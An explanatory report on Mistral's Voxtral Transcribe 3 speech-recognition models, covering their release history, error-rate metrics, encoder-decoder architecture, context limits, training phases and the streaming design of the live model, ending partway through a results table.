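# Voxtral Transcribe 3, Mistral's speech transcription model

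## What is Voxtral Transcribe 3?

Voxtral Transcribe 3 is a family of three speech-to-text models from Mistral, an AI company in Paris. Two transcribe finished recordings, and the third transcribes live speech while the speaker is still talking. Mistral put all three on sale on 20 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*, as part of a larger release called Voxtral 3. That release also included Voxtral TTS 3, a model that reads text aloud, and Voice Agents, a kit for building programs that hold spoken conversations. The *Changelog* labels all four models "Public Preview", a stage before what Mistral calls general availability.

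Six weeks later, on 1 December, Mistral published *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a long technical post on how the models work, how Mistral trained them and how they score. The post came after the launch, although its title begins with the name of the models and it contains most of the detailed results. Cornelißen (2026) had already listed all three models with their prices on 21 October in *Voxtral 3*, an article for the German site KIberblick.

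### The three models

In this report, Mini means Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3, Small means Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, and Realtime 3 means Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3. Each costs less than one US cent per minute of audio.

Mini is the cheaper model for recorded files. It can label speakers, mark when each segment starts and ends, and take a list of unusual words in advance. Small is for recordings where quality matters more. Despite its name, Small is much larger than Mini. Mini has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Mistral built Small from a language model with 119 billion.

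Realtime 3 is for live captions and voice agents. Its main setting is the delay, which is how long the model must wait after a word before writing it. According to Mistral's *Voice*, the overview page of its audio documentation, developers can set the delay anywhere from 80 to 1,200 milliseconds, or at 2,400. Realtime 3 also does end-of-turn detection, which estimates whether a speaker has finished or is only pausing. Voice agents need this to avoid cutting callers off or waiting too long to answer.

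*Voxtral 3*, Mistral's October announcement, calls Small state of the art (as good as or better than any rival on the tests in question) both at transcription across more than 50 languages and at telling speakers apart. Mistral says that Small outperforms OpenAI's Whisper, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It also says that both Small and Mini do better on technical terms when the user supplies those terms, or some free text about the subject, beforehand. In its December post, Mistral makes a slightly more modest claim about transcription. It reports that Small beats the same three rivals and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe on average, and that it matches Microsoft AI Transcribe 2. A tie for first place can still count as state of the art, but it is a weaker result than the October announcement suggested. All of these claims come from Mistral and are based on tests it ran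 itself.

### Turning speech into text

Automatic speech recognition is the task of converting speech to text. It is hard partly because people run words together, drop endings and talk over each other, and many different words sound the same. A recognizer therefore has to combine the sound with some knowledge of which words tend to follow others.

The Voxtral models transcribe speech using two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers describing each short stretch of audio. The decoder then writes the transcript from those vectors. It is a language model, similar to the ones behind chatbots, and it writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. Each token depends on both the audio and the text so far, which helps when the recording is muffled. After "a cream with", for example,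 the decoder is more likely to write "hydrocortisone" than another word with a similar rhythm. Relying on the earlier text can also lead the decoder to write a fluent phrase that nobody spoke.

A model transcribing a finished recording can use later speech to interpret what came earlier, but a live model has to produce text before the speaker has finished. A live model that writes "200" as soon as it hears "two hundred" will be wrong if the speaker then adds "and six". Waiting longer gives the model more context, but it also makes captions lag behind the speaker and voice agents feel slow. Mistral therefore sells a separate model for live speech and lets the user choose the delay.

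Diarization is an optional feature that labels each part of a transcript with its speaker. The labels are normally anonymous, such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", but Mistral lets users supply reference clips of known voices so that the labels become names. Context biasing, also optional, lets users supply a list of terms in advance. It is meant to help with names, drugs and product terms, which speech recognizers get wrong most often.

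### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the model's text with a correct transcript, in whichever way gives the fewest mistakes. It then counts the words that the model replaced with others (substitutions, $S$), the words it left out (deletions, $D$) and the words it added (insertions, $I$), and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript ($N$):

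$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a receptionist says a sentence of ten words and the model makes one mistake of each kind:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | the | doctor | will | see | you | on | Tuesday | at | nine | thirty | – |
| **Model** | the | doctor | will | see | you | – | Tuesday | at | five | thirty | pm |

The model dropped "on", wrote "five" for "nine" and added "pm". That is three errors over ten words, so the WER is 30%. Lower is better, and the WER can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words that nobody said.

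WER counts the three errors equally, although the missing "on" is harmless and the wrong hour means a missed appointment. This matters for Mistral's intended uses, such as voice agents. In the company's demonstration of one, a caller reads out the number 4420 1187 so that the agent can fetch a doctor's letter. One wrong digit would barely change the WER of the whole call, but the agent would look up the wrong letter. A low average WER is therefore good evidence that a transcript is readable, but much weaker evidence that the names and numbers in it are right.

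Differences in spelling conventions can be miscounted as errors. If the model writes "9:30" where the correct transcript has "nine thirty", evaluators who simply compare the words would count two errors, even though the transcription is right. They therefore first run both texts through a normalizer, a program that removes differences in spelling, case and punctuation. The choice of normalizer can change the scores. Mistral published its own as open-source software with the December post.

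Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so two people can disagree about how many words a sentence has. For these languages, evaluators use the character error rate (CER), which is the same formula with characters in place of words. Mistral also uses it for Korean. The receptionist's sentence has 40 characters without spaces. The model dropped two of them ("on"), replaced two (the n's of "nine") and added two ("pm"), so the transcript has a CER of 6/40, or 15%, compared with a WER of 30%. A score of 5% in Japanese therefore does not mean the same quality as a score of 5% in German. Mistral's headline average in October combines both measures, with 41 languages scored by word and four by character. The average is still fair for ranking models, since every model is tested on the same mix, but it is not strictly a word error rate.

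Mistral's headline numbers are also macro-averages, which give each language's score equal weight, so a single language can decide which model ranks first. For example, the company's first paper on these models, *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues, 2025), reported that Mistral's larger model beat every open and closed competitor on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings. Its average WER over eight languages was about 5.6%, against 5.9% for ElevenLabs' Scribe. But Scribe made fewer errors in seven of the eight languages. It had the worse average only because of Hindi, where its WER was 17.3% and Voxtral's was 9.0%. A customer with French or Dutch recordings would have done better with Scribe.

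### From Whisper to version 3

Speech recognition models are usually compared with Whisper, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. Liu and colleagues based the encoder of the first Voxtral models on Whisper large-v3, and Mistral still included that version in its comparisons in December 2026. The software developer Simon Willison calls the whole Voxtral line a "Whisper-like model family" (Willison (2026), in *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound*).

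Mistral released the first Voxtral models on 15 July 2025. The two main ones, Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini, were audio chat models with about 24 and 5 billion parameters. They could transcribe a recording, answer questions about it, summarize it or translate it. Mistral also offered Voxtral Mini Transcribe, which Liu and colleagues had trained on transcription only, and the present family descends from this model. On FLEURS, a test set of sentences read aloud in many languages, Voxtral Small had a lower WER than Whisper large-v3 in all nine languages that the team reported. The gap was small in Italian (2.6% against 2.7%) and large in Hindi (7.7% against 28.9%).

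Sources disagree on whether that generation covered eight languages or nine. Mistral's *Voxtral Small 1.0 (24B)*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, lists eight: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Hindi, German, Dutch and Italian. *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model with lower costs*, The Decoder's news report on the launch, lists the same eight, but Mistral counts nine in the December 2026 post. The ninth is almost certainly Arabic, which Liu and colleagues tested but the model page leaves out. Their results suggest a reason for the omission, since Voxtral Small had a WER of 13.4% in Arabic on FLEURS and 62% on Common Voice, where every other model they tried was also above 45%. Eight therefore seems the better figure for what Mistral advertised in 2025.

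The second generation, Voxtral Transcribe 2, followed on 4 February 2026 and dropped the chat functions to concentrate on transcription. It consisted of Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 for recordings and Voxtral Realtime for live speech. The launch post, Mistral's *Voxtral transcribes at the speed of sound* (2026), lists 13 languages for both models, adding Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian to the original eight. Much of what Mistral now promotes in version 3 first appeared in version 2, including diarization, context biasing and a live model with an adjustable delay. Mistral said that context biasing took up to 100 words or phrases and was experimental outside English, and that when two people spoke at once the recording model typically transcribed only one of them. The maximum length of a recording rose from 30 minutes to three hours. Willison, who is independent of Mistral, tried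 the live demonstration by talking quickly and using programmers' jargon and was "very impressed", though this was a single informal trial in English.

Version 3 supports roughly four times as many languages as the previous version. It also brought back a large model, this time only for transcription, after a February release that had only Mini-sized models. Context biasing now accepts free text about the subject as well as a list of terms, and the live model can now detect the end of a speaker's turn.

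Mistral says the new Mini handles up to 60 minutes of audio, down from the three hours in a single request that it advertised for the previous Mini. More importantly, nobody can download any of the four Voxtral 3 models. The chat models of 2025 and the live model of February 2026 had open weights, meaning that anyone could download them and run them on their own machines. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a French review of the launch, pointed out that Voxtral 3 is the first Voxtral generation without an open model.

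The new Mini is the intended replacement for the older recording model. Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2* (2026), the documentation page for the older model, lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026, eleven days after the launch of version 3, and directs developers to the new Mini for new integrations. Mistral treats deprecation and retirement as separate steps. When it is about to switch a model off, it also announces a retirement date, as it did in September for an older version of its document-reading model.

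## How does the model turn a recording into text?

Small and Mini turn the sound into a chart of its frequencies, convert the chart into vectors, merge those into fewer vectors, and then write the transcript one token at a time. Mistral describes this design only briefly in the December post and says it follows the first Voxtral models, so most of the detail below comes from *Voxtral*, the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues. Mistral may have changed some of it since.

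Mistral's *Transcriptions audio*, a reference page for programmers, shows the output, including the number of tokens, that a 2025 Voxtral Mini model returned for Mistral's sample file, a 203-second address by Barack Obama.

### From sound to vectors

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, in this case 16,000 per second. The first step converts the list into a log-Mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and pitch along the other. A new column starts every hundredth of a second, and each of its 128 cells holds the strength of the sound in one band of frequencies. "Mel" refers to the spacing of the bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. "Log" means the grid stores the logarithm of the strength, so a quiet consonant still shows up next to a loud vowel.

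The grid then goes into the audio encoder. In 2025 this was the encoder of Whisper large-v3, with 640 million parameters. Its first layers halve the number of columns, which leaves 50 vectors a second. The remaining layers use self-attention, a calculation that updates each vector with information from the others. The encoder is bidirectional, so the others include later sounds as well as earlier ones. (Realtime 3 has a causal encoder, which uses only earlier sound.)

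Whisper's encoder accepts exactly 30 seconds of audio, so Liu and colleagues cut longer recordings into 30-second chunks, encoded each chunk separately and joined the results. This also saves computing. An hour of audio gives 180,000 vectors, and comparing every vector with every other would take 120 times as many comparisons as comparing them only within each chunk. But the encoder cannot use anything outside the current chunk, so if a word straddles two chunks, the decoder has to join the halves.

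The last chunk is usually too short, so the software pads it with silence. Liu and colleagues tried removing the padding and letting the encoder's weights adapt. English results on FLEURS barely changed, but the French word error rate rose by half a percentage point, so they kept the padding. Because of the padding, the 2025 model treated the Obama file as 210 seconds long, or seven full chunks.

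### Merging four vectors into one

The encoder produces 50 vectors a second, so half an hour of speech would fill 90,000 places in the decoder's input, which would take a lot of memory and slow the model down. Mistral therefore puts an adapter between the encoder and the decoder. The adapter is a small neural network that merges every four vectors into one, leaving 12.5 a second. In 2025 it had 25 million parameters in Mini and 52 million in Small.

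Liu and colleagues chose the factor of four by experiment. They trained versions that passed 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 vectors a second to the decoder, and compared them on English and French transcription and on Llama QA, a test of spoken questions. Transcription accuracy barely fell at 25 or 12.5, but at 6.25 the French WER rose by more than a percentage point. On Llama QA, the version with 12.5 vectors a second scored 1.5% higher than the one with 50.

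The team guessed that at 12.5 audio vectors a second, each vector holds about as much information as one token of text. The Obama file casts some doubt on this because it has about four audio vectors for every token of the transcript, although the speaker's slow pace and long pauses account for part of that. The choice of 12.5 doesn't depend on this guess, but the test behind it was narrow. The transcription half of the experiment covered two languages, and Mistral now uses the same rate for 53.

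These are the counts for the Obama file at each stage:

| Stage | Rate per second | Count for the padded file |
|---|---|---|
| Sound measurements | 16,000 | 3,360,000 |
| Spectrogram columns | 100 | 21,000 |
| Vectors from the encoder | 50 | 10,500 |
| Vectors from the adapter | 12.5 | 2,625 |
| Tokens of transcript | about 3 | 635 |

Readers can check the last two rows against the token counts in the response. Of the 3,264 tokens, 4 are instructions and 635 are transcript. The remaining 2,625 match 210 seconds of audio at 12.5 vectors a second.

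### A decoder that starts from a text model

The decoder is a language model that Mistral had already trained on text. Mistral connects it to the encoder and the adapter, then trains all three together on speech. The decoder has already learned spelling, grammar and the names of things from text, and has to learn how words sound. Mini's decoder started as Ministral 3B and Small's as Mistral Small 4. Mistral found that larger text models helped most with the names of medicines, places and well-known people.

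The 2025 Mini and Small models had the same 640-million-parameter encoder, but Mini's decoder had 3.6 billion parameters and Small's had 22.9 billion. For version 3, Mistral has published Mini's total of 4 billion parameters, but the architecture section of the December post doesn't include the size of the encoder or the adapter.

Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mistral (2026) announced the model in March with 128 experts, 4 of which process any given token. About 6 billion parameters are then active, or 8 billion with the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a setup guide from the makers of a popular program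 for running language models, gives 6.5 billion and mentions one more expert that all tokens share. By any of these counts, between 5 and 7% of the parameters are active at a time.

Small should therefore need much less computation than its size suggests, assuming that Mistral kept the experts as they were when it retrained the model on speech. It has about 30 times as many parameters as Mini but probably does only about twice as much arithmetic per token. It also does less arithmetic per token than the 2025 version of Small, which used its whole decoder for every token. However, all 119 billion parameters have to be loaded into memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

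### One sequence, several modes

The decoder works on a single sequence that begins with the audio and ends with the transcript. In between are some optional markers, special tokens that tell it what kind of transcript to write. Suppose a pharmacist asks a customer "Which cream was it?" and the customer answers "The hydrocortisone one", all within six seconds. The pharmacy's software asks for speaker labels and supplies "hydrocortisone" as a bias term, but does not name the language. The sequence would then look like this:

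| Part, in order | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Always there | Mistral's service |
| Audio vectors | 75, or 375 if the clip is padded to 30 seconds | Encoder and adapter |
| Bias marker and terms | "hydrocortisone" | The setting `context_bias` |
| Repeat marker | Always there | Mistral's service |
| Marker asking for the language | Included, as the request names none | Mistral's service |
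| Timestamp marker | Included | The setting `diarize` |
| Speaker marker | Included | The setting `diarize` |
| Language tag | English | Decoder |
| Text | Speaker 1, 0.4 to 1.7 s, "Which cream was it?"; speaker 2, 2.3 to 3.9 s, "The hydrocortisone one." | Decoder |
| End marker | Ends the transcript | Decoder |

The order of the parts comes from Mistral, but the arrangement of labels and times within the text is a plausible guess, because the December post does not show an example.

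All the audio comes before any of the text, so the decoder has the whole conversation when it writes the first word. It can use the customer's answer to make out the pharmacist's question. The bias terms come after the audio, and the encoder never receives them, so supplying "hydrocortisone" doesn't change how the model processes the sound. It only makes the decoder more likely to write that word when the sound is ambiguous.

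The repeat marker dates from 2025, when Liu and colleagues trained the models for two tasks, using two patterns of data. In the repetition pattern, audio was paired with its own transcript, which teaches transcription. In the continuation pattern, audio was paired with the text of what the speaker said next, which is closer to holding a conversation. The same audio could have two correct outputs, so the marker indicated which one the model should write.

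In the team's tests, models trained only on the repetition pattern transcribed well but scored close to zero on spoken questions. Models trained only on continuation answered the questions well but had a word error rate of almost 60%. Models trained on an even mix did each task about as well as the models trained only on the pattern suited to it.

Mistral trains version 3 on repetition only, since the models no longer chat. The marker therefore no longer selects between two tasks, and mostly shows where the input ends and the transcript begins. Judging by the 2025 results, specializing may also have made the models a little more accurate. That year's transcription-only Mini had a lower WER on FLEURS than the chat version in eight of nine languages, all but Hindi. The gap was large in Arabic, at 14.6% against 25.4%. However, these results don't isolate the effect of specializing, because the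 chat version also went through further training on answering questions.

#### How the markers work as switches

Mistral says it masks the optional markers during training and fills them in when a customer uses the model. Masking a token usually means leaving it out of the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The model still reads the marker and has to predict what follows it, but it isn't trained to predict the marker itself. Such training would be pointless, because nothing in a recording indicates whether a customer wants speaker labels.

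Training examples with the speaker marker have transcripts with speaker labels, and examples without it have plain transcripts, so the model learns to label speakers only when the marker is present. When a request arrives, the service adds the chosen markers to the sequence and the decoder continues from there. The same weights can therefore produce plain text, text with speaker labels or text with timestamps.

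Developers control three of these choices:

- `diarize=True` adds the timestamp and speaker markers. The decoder then writes an identifier for each speaker and the times at which that person starts and stops.
- `language="en"` fills in the language tag, here for English. This is language forcing. Without it, the decoder can identify the language and write the tag itself, if the marker asking for the language is present.
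- `context_bias` inserts the bias marker and whatever the user supplies. Mistral's own example contains one name and one full sentence, so terms and free text go into the same list.

Forcing the language matters because every later token depends on the language tag. If the decoder mistakes a short Norwegian clip for Danish, it will tend to keep using Danish spelling. A wrong setting from the user could cause the same error, so leaving the language unset is safer when it is uncertain.

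Mistral's *Offline Transcription* guide for version 2 says that timestamps do not work together with the language setting. The version 3 sequence can include both. The older model could also give a time for every word, while Mistral lists only segment timestamps for the new Mini. Without word timestamps, Mini would be less useful for making word-by-word subtitles.

### How long can a recording be?

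A language model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, and this span is called its context. The audio vectors and bias terms count towards the limit, as does the transcript, because the decoder has to process what it has already written. At 12.5 vectors a second, a minute of audio takes up 750 places in the context, half an hour takes up 22,500, and an hour takes up 45,000.

Mistral's *Voxtral Mini Transcribe* (2025), the documentation page for the first transcription-only model, lists a context of 32k, or 32,768 tokens. An hour of audio would not have fitted, even with no room left for the transcript. For the new Mini, Mistral gives a context of 65,536, exactly twice as much. The table adds a transcript at the pace of the Obama file, which is about 188 tokens a minute:

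| Recording | Audio vectors | Transcript tokens | Total | Fits in 32,768? | Fits in 65,536? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22,500 | 5,600 | 28,100 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 minutes | 30,000 | 7,500 | 37,500 | No | Yes |
| 60 minutes | 45,000 | 11,300 | 56,300 | No | Yes |
| 3 hours | 135,000 | 33,800 | 168,800 | No | No |

According to the Hugging Face documentation for *Voxtral*, the 2025 models could handle up to 30 minutes of audio for transcription but up to 40 for answering questions. The second row shows why. Forty minutes of audio left about 2,800 tokens, which is enough for a question and a short answer but far too few for a full transcript.

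Sixty minutes of audio is close to the new Mini's limit. It leaves about 20,500 tokens for everything else, or roughly 340 a minute. The Obama transcript needs just over half of that, but Obama speaks slowly and alone. A fast discussion produces more words, speaker labels and timestamps add tokens, and some languages need more tokens for the same content. A busy hour-long meeting with a long vocabulary list could exceed the limit, so it would be safer to split the recording in two.

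The previous Mini accepted up to three hours of audio, which at 12.5 vectors a second would take more than twice the new Mini's context. The older model may have had a much longer context, or the service may have split long files and joined the transcripts. Mistral leaves the context length blank on the older model's page, so it is hard to tell which.

A customer with a three-hour hearing now needs at least three requests to Mini. Splitting the recording also makes speaker labels unreliable across files, because "speaker 1" in the second file may not be the same person as "speaker 1" in the first. Reference clips of the speakers' voices should help, if available.

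Mistral's 60-minute figure applies to Mini, and its overview of the models gives no context length for Small. The text model behind Small has a context of 256k tokens, enough for almost six hours of audio vectors. Small may not be able to transcribe recordings that long, because models tend to become unreliable on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. Mistral does not say how long Small's training recordings were.

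### Four phases of training

Mistral trained the version 3 models in four phases and describes each in a sentence or less.

**Pre-training** was the longest stage. The model receives audio and predicts the transcript token by token. After each batch, training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct tokens more likely. In 2025, Liu and colleagues prepared the data by cutting recordings into short segments, using other models to find where speech began and ended and where the speaker changed. When a recording had no transcript, they had an existing speech recognizer write one. They first trained only the adapter, with the encoder and decoder frozen. This helped the chat models answer questions but made no real difference to transcription.

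**Context extension** then doubled the length of input that the model can handle. Mistral used YaRN, a published method that changes how a model keeps track of position. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside its vectors. At position $m$, pair $i$ turns through the angle

$$m\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the speed of that pair. Some pairs turn quickly and help to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Others turn so slowly that they do not complete a single rotation over the whole training length, and these show roughly how far apart two distant tokens are. If the input is twice as long as before, the slow pairs reach angles that the model has never seen, and its predictions get worse.

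To double the context, YaRN halves the speed of the slowest pairs by replacing $\theta_i$ with $\theta_i/2$, so position 60,000 gets the angle that position 30,000 used to have. It doesn't change the fast pairs, because slowing them would blur the order of nearby words, and it adjusts the pairs in between by a smaller amount. It also slightly sharpens the model's attention, which would otherwise spread too thinly over the longer input. After fairly brief further training, the model can use the new length.

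The third and final phase was a short **learning-rate cooldown**, in which Mistral lowered the learning rate and used only high-quality examples. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps are useful early on, but later they keep the model from settling into a good solution. The last examples a model is trained on tend to affect its behavior strongly, so it makes sense to use the cleanest transcripts at the end. Mistral does not say what it counted as high quality.

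The last phase was **offline direct preference optimization**, or DPO. Instead of showing the model one correct answer, DPO shows it two and says which is better. For a recording $x$ with a better transcript $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

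Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a transcript, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this phase began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ grows for the better transcript relative to the worse one. "Offline" means that the developers prepare the pairs in advance, whereas in online DPO the model keeps producing new candidates as it trains.

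DPO suits faults that are easy to recognize but rare in ordinary training. For example, if a model sometimes writes the same phrase ten times, developers can pair that output with a correct transcript and train the model to prefer the correct one. Mistral says this phase fixed "targeted issues" but doesn't name them.

The 2025 results suggest a reason for choosing offline DPO. Liu and colleagues tried both online and offline DPO to improve their chat models' answers. For Small, online DPO gave better answers but raised the average WER on short English recordings from 6.31% to 6.50%. Offline DPO left it almost unchanged, at 6.32%. A small loss of accuracy might be acceptable in a chat model, but not in one that only transcribes. The team's method of ranking answers would not have worked for transcription either, because it used a text model that was given a transcript instead of the audio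 and so could not check whether a transcript matched the sound.

In describing the training, Mistral mentions "a large variety of audios" but does not give the number of hours, the sources or a breakdown by language. It also does not say how many of the transcripts came from people and how many from other speech recognizers, whose mistakes a new model can pick up. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the training data overlapped with the public recordings Mistral uses for its tests. They also cannot inspect the weights, which they could do with the open models of 2025.

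## How does it transcribe while someone is still speaking?

Realtime 3 processes sound in 80-millisecond steps, and after each step it either writes a piece of text or waits. Mistral says in the December post that the design is similar to that of Voxtral Realtime, its live model of February 2026, and describes the differences in a few lines. The description below is therefore based mostly on the earlier model's paper, *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) by Liu, Ehrenberg, Lo and colleagues.

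### Why short chunks cause errors

The simplest way to produce live captions is to feed audio in chunks, as it arrives, to a model built for finished recordings. This works reasonably well when the chunks last several seconds, but accuracy falls when they are shorter.

One reason is that chunks can end in the middle of a word. If the speaker says "nineteen" and the chunk ends after "nine", the model writes "nine" and then has to transcribe "teen" separately. The larger problem, according to *Voxtral Realtime*, is that short chunks don't match the model's training. An offline encoder is bidirectional, so it learned to interpret each sound using the audio after it, usually several seconds' worth. Within a half-second chunk, a sound is followed by only a quarter of a second of audio on average. The model rarely had so little later audio in training, and the mismatch gets worse as the chunks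 get shorter.

Developers can reduce these errors by running the model repeatedly on a growing stretch of audio and showing only the words that stay the same from one run to the next. But this takes more computing, and waiting for two runs to agree adds delay. The method is especially wasteful with Whisper, whose encoder always processes 30 seconds of audio, so half a second of speech has to be padded with 29.5 seconds of silence.

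During training, as in use, a streaming model never receives sound from beyond the permitted delay, so it learns to transcribe without it. Speech researchers have built such models for more than a decade, mostly with a specialized architecture called a neural transducer. The February model instead follows Delayed Streams Modeling, a 2025 method that uses an ordinary language model as the decoder. This allowed Mistral to start from Ministral 3B, the text model it also used for Mini.

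### An encoder that never looks ahead

The February model's encoder is causal, meaning each vector depends only on the current sound and the 15 seconds before it. Whisper's encoder also uses later sound, so the team trained a new one from scratch. The new encoder has 970 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as Whisper's.

A causal encoder also saves computation, because later sound can't change the vectors it has already computed. A bidirectional encoder would have to recompute earlier vectors whenever new sound arrived.

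The model can still use some later sound, but only through the decoder. If the decoder waits 480 milliseconds after a word before writing it, it receives six more audio vectors, which may show how the sentence goes on. Each vector covers 80 milliseconds because, as in the offline models, an adapter merges every four encoder vectors into one. The delay is therefore always a multiple of 80 milliseconds.

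A stream can in principle run forever, because the encoder's memory is limited to the last 15 seconds and the decoder's to the last 8,192 steps, or just under 11 minutes. If a speaker spells out a surname at the start of a meeting, the decoder can't access it directly half an hour later. The software that runs the model may still limit a stream's length. vLLM's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602*, a setup guide for the February model, lists a context of 131,072 tokens, which is almost three hours at this rate.

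Mistral lists grouped-query attention as a feature of Realtime 3's encoder, while the February paper mentions it only for the decoder. The technique lets parts of the attention calculation share stored data, which should reduce the memory each live session needs.

### One token every 80 milliseconds

The live model processes audio and text together, whereas Mini and Small take in one long sequence with all the audio before the text. At each step, the live model's decoder adds the vector for the newest 80 milliseconds of sound to the vector for the token it wrote last, processes the sum, and writes exactly one token.

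Most of the time there is no text to write yet, so the decoder outputs a padding token, which means "wait". Once a word is complete and the delay has passed, it outputs a word-boundary token, then the pieces of the word, one per step.

Suppose a customer says "eczema", the word ends at 400 milliseconds, and the delay is 480. Writing then starts at about 880 milliseconds. If the word consists of three pieces, the steps look like this:

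| Sound received so far | What the decoder writes |
|---|---|
| 80 to 800 ms | A padding token at each of the ten steps |
| 880 ms | The word-boundary token |
| 960 ms | "ec" |
| 1,040 ms | "ze" |
| 1,120 ms | "ma" |
| From 1,200 ms | Padding, until the next word is due |

The whole word appears on the screen 720 milliseconds after the customer finishes saying it, although the delay is set to 480 milliseconds. The setting is the minimum wait before the model starts writing, and long words take longer to write out. Network and computing time add to the 720 milliseconds.

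This scheme limits the model to 12.5 tokens a second, including the padding and boundary tokens. The Obama address needed only about three text tokens a second, so the limit leaves plenty of room for English, but less for fast speech in a language whose words split into many tokens. The hardware also has to complete a step every 80 milliseconds, or the captions will fall further and further behind. According to vLLM, the February model runs fast enough on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

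When short words such as "of a" become due in the same step, the decoder writes one boundary token for the whole group. When the team instead put a boundary token before every word, the model learned much more slowly and made more errors. This is probably because the decoder had learned to write from ordinary text, which has no markers between words, and grouping interrupts the text less often.

#### Running a fast and a slow stream together

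The decoder only adds text, so if it has written "200" and the speaker continues with "and six", it can't go back and change the number to "206".

Mistral's *Realtime*, the guide for the February model, suggests a way around this. The developer sends the same audio to two sessions, one with a delay of 240 milliseconds and one with a delay of 2,400. The program shows the slow transcript as settled text, followed by the words that only the fast transcript includes so far, in another color. Viewers get captions quickly, and the program corrects them about two seconds later. Realtime 3 accepts both delays, so this method should work with it too, but the developer would have to run two sessions for every speaker.

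### How the decoder knows how long to wait

The right token at a given moment depends on the delay. At 880 milliseconds in the example above, the decoder should write the boundary token if the delay is 480 milliseconds, but should still be waiting if it is 960. The same weights have to handle both delays, so the model needs the delay as an input.

Mistral does this with adaptive RMS normalization, or Ada RMS-Norm, which it also uses in Realtime 3. The February decoder has 26 layers, and each layer performs two calculations in turn:

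$$h = x + \text{Attn}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$$

$$y = h + \text{FFN}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h) \odot (1 + g(\tau))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, a list of 3,072 numbers for the current step, and $y$ is the vector that leaves it. RMSNorm rescales a vector's numbers to a standard typical size, which keeps training stable. Attn is self-attention, which brings in information from earlier steps. Adding its result to $x$ gives $h$. FFN is a feed-forward network, which processes the current step's vector on its own.

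The delay is $\tau$, and a very small neural network uses it to compute $g(\tau)$, a list of 3,072 numbers. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists position by position. If a number in $g(\tau)$ is 0, the corresponding feature reaches the feed-forward network unchanged. If it is 0.5, the feature becomes 50% stronger, and if it is −1, the feature disappears. The delay therefore adjusts the strength of features in every layer, and during training the model learns which ones to strengthen or weaken so that it writes sooner or later.

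The small networks pass the delay through only 32 units and together add 5 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model. That total is consistent with one network in each of the 26 layers, since two tables of 32 by 3,072 numbers per layer would come to 5.1 million.

The team compared Ada RMS-Norm with two simpler methods on three languages. One adds the delay to the decoder's input, as the original Delayed Streams Modeling does. The other puts a special token for the delay into the text, but the token drops out of the decoder's window after 11 minutes, so the software has to keep repeating it. The two simpler methods did about equally well, but the model learned faster with Ada RMS-Norm and ended with a lower word error rate.

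### Training with random delays

To train the model, the team needed recordings with a transcript and the time each word was spoken. For each example, the training program picked a random delay from 80 to 2,400 milliseconds, in steps of 80, and placed the words in the target text to match. Because the model was trained on all 30 delays, users can choose one without needing a separate model for each.

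The new encoder started with random weights, while the decoder was already a capable language model. Training both from the start could have damaged the decoder, because it would have been adapting to meaningless audio vectors. The team therefore froze the decoder for the first 5% of training and trained only the encoder and adapter, then trained everything together for the remaining 95%.

During training, the model began to ignore the audio. The decoder adds the audio vector to the vector of the last token, but the text vectors kept growing while the audio vectors shrank. The sum became mostly text, so the model relied more and more on guessing the next word from the previous ones. The team traced this to the scores the decoder gives to possible next tokens, which were growing without limit. The decoder uses the same table of numbers to turn tokens into vectors and to score them, so larger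 scores meant larger text vectors. The team fixed the problem by adding a penalty on large scores.

Another improvement, which required no training, was to give the model 32 steps of silence (about two and a half seconds) before the first real sound. This adds no delay, since the model can process the silence all at once before the speaker begins. At a delay of 480 milliseconds, the added silence reduced the error rate on long English recordings from 10.98% to 7.73%. On FLEURS, the rate fell much less, from 9.06% to 8.72%. The team suspects that the model, like other language models, directs attention to the first few positions when nothing else is relevant, but did not test this.

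### How much accuracy does waiting buy?

The following results are average error rates, in percent, for the February model, not Realtime 3. FLEURS, the set of read sentences, covers 13 languages in these results.

| Model | Delay | Short English clips | Long English recordings | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 240 ms | 9.95 | 9.29 | 10.80 | 19.22 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 ms | 8.47 | 7.73 | 8.72 | 15.24 |
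| Voxtral Realtime | 960 ms | 7.94 | 7.13 | 7.70 | 11.99 |
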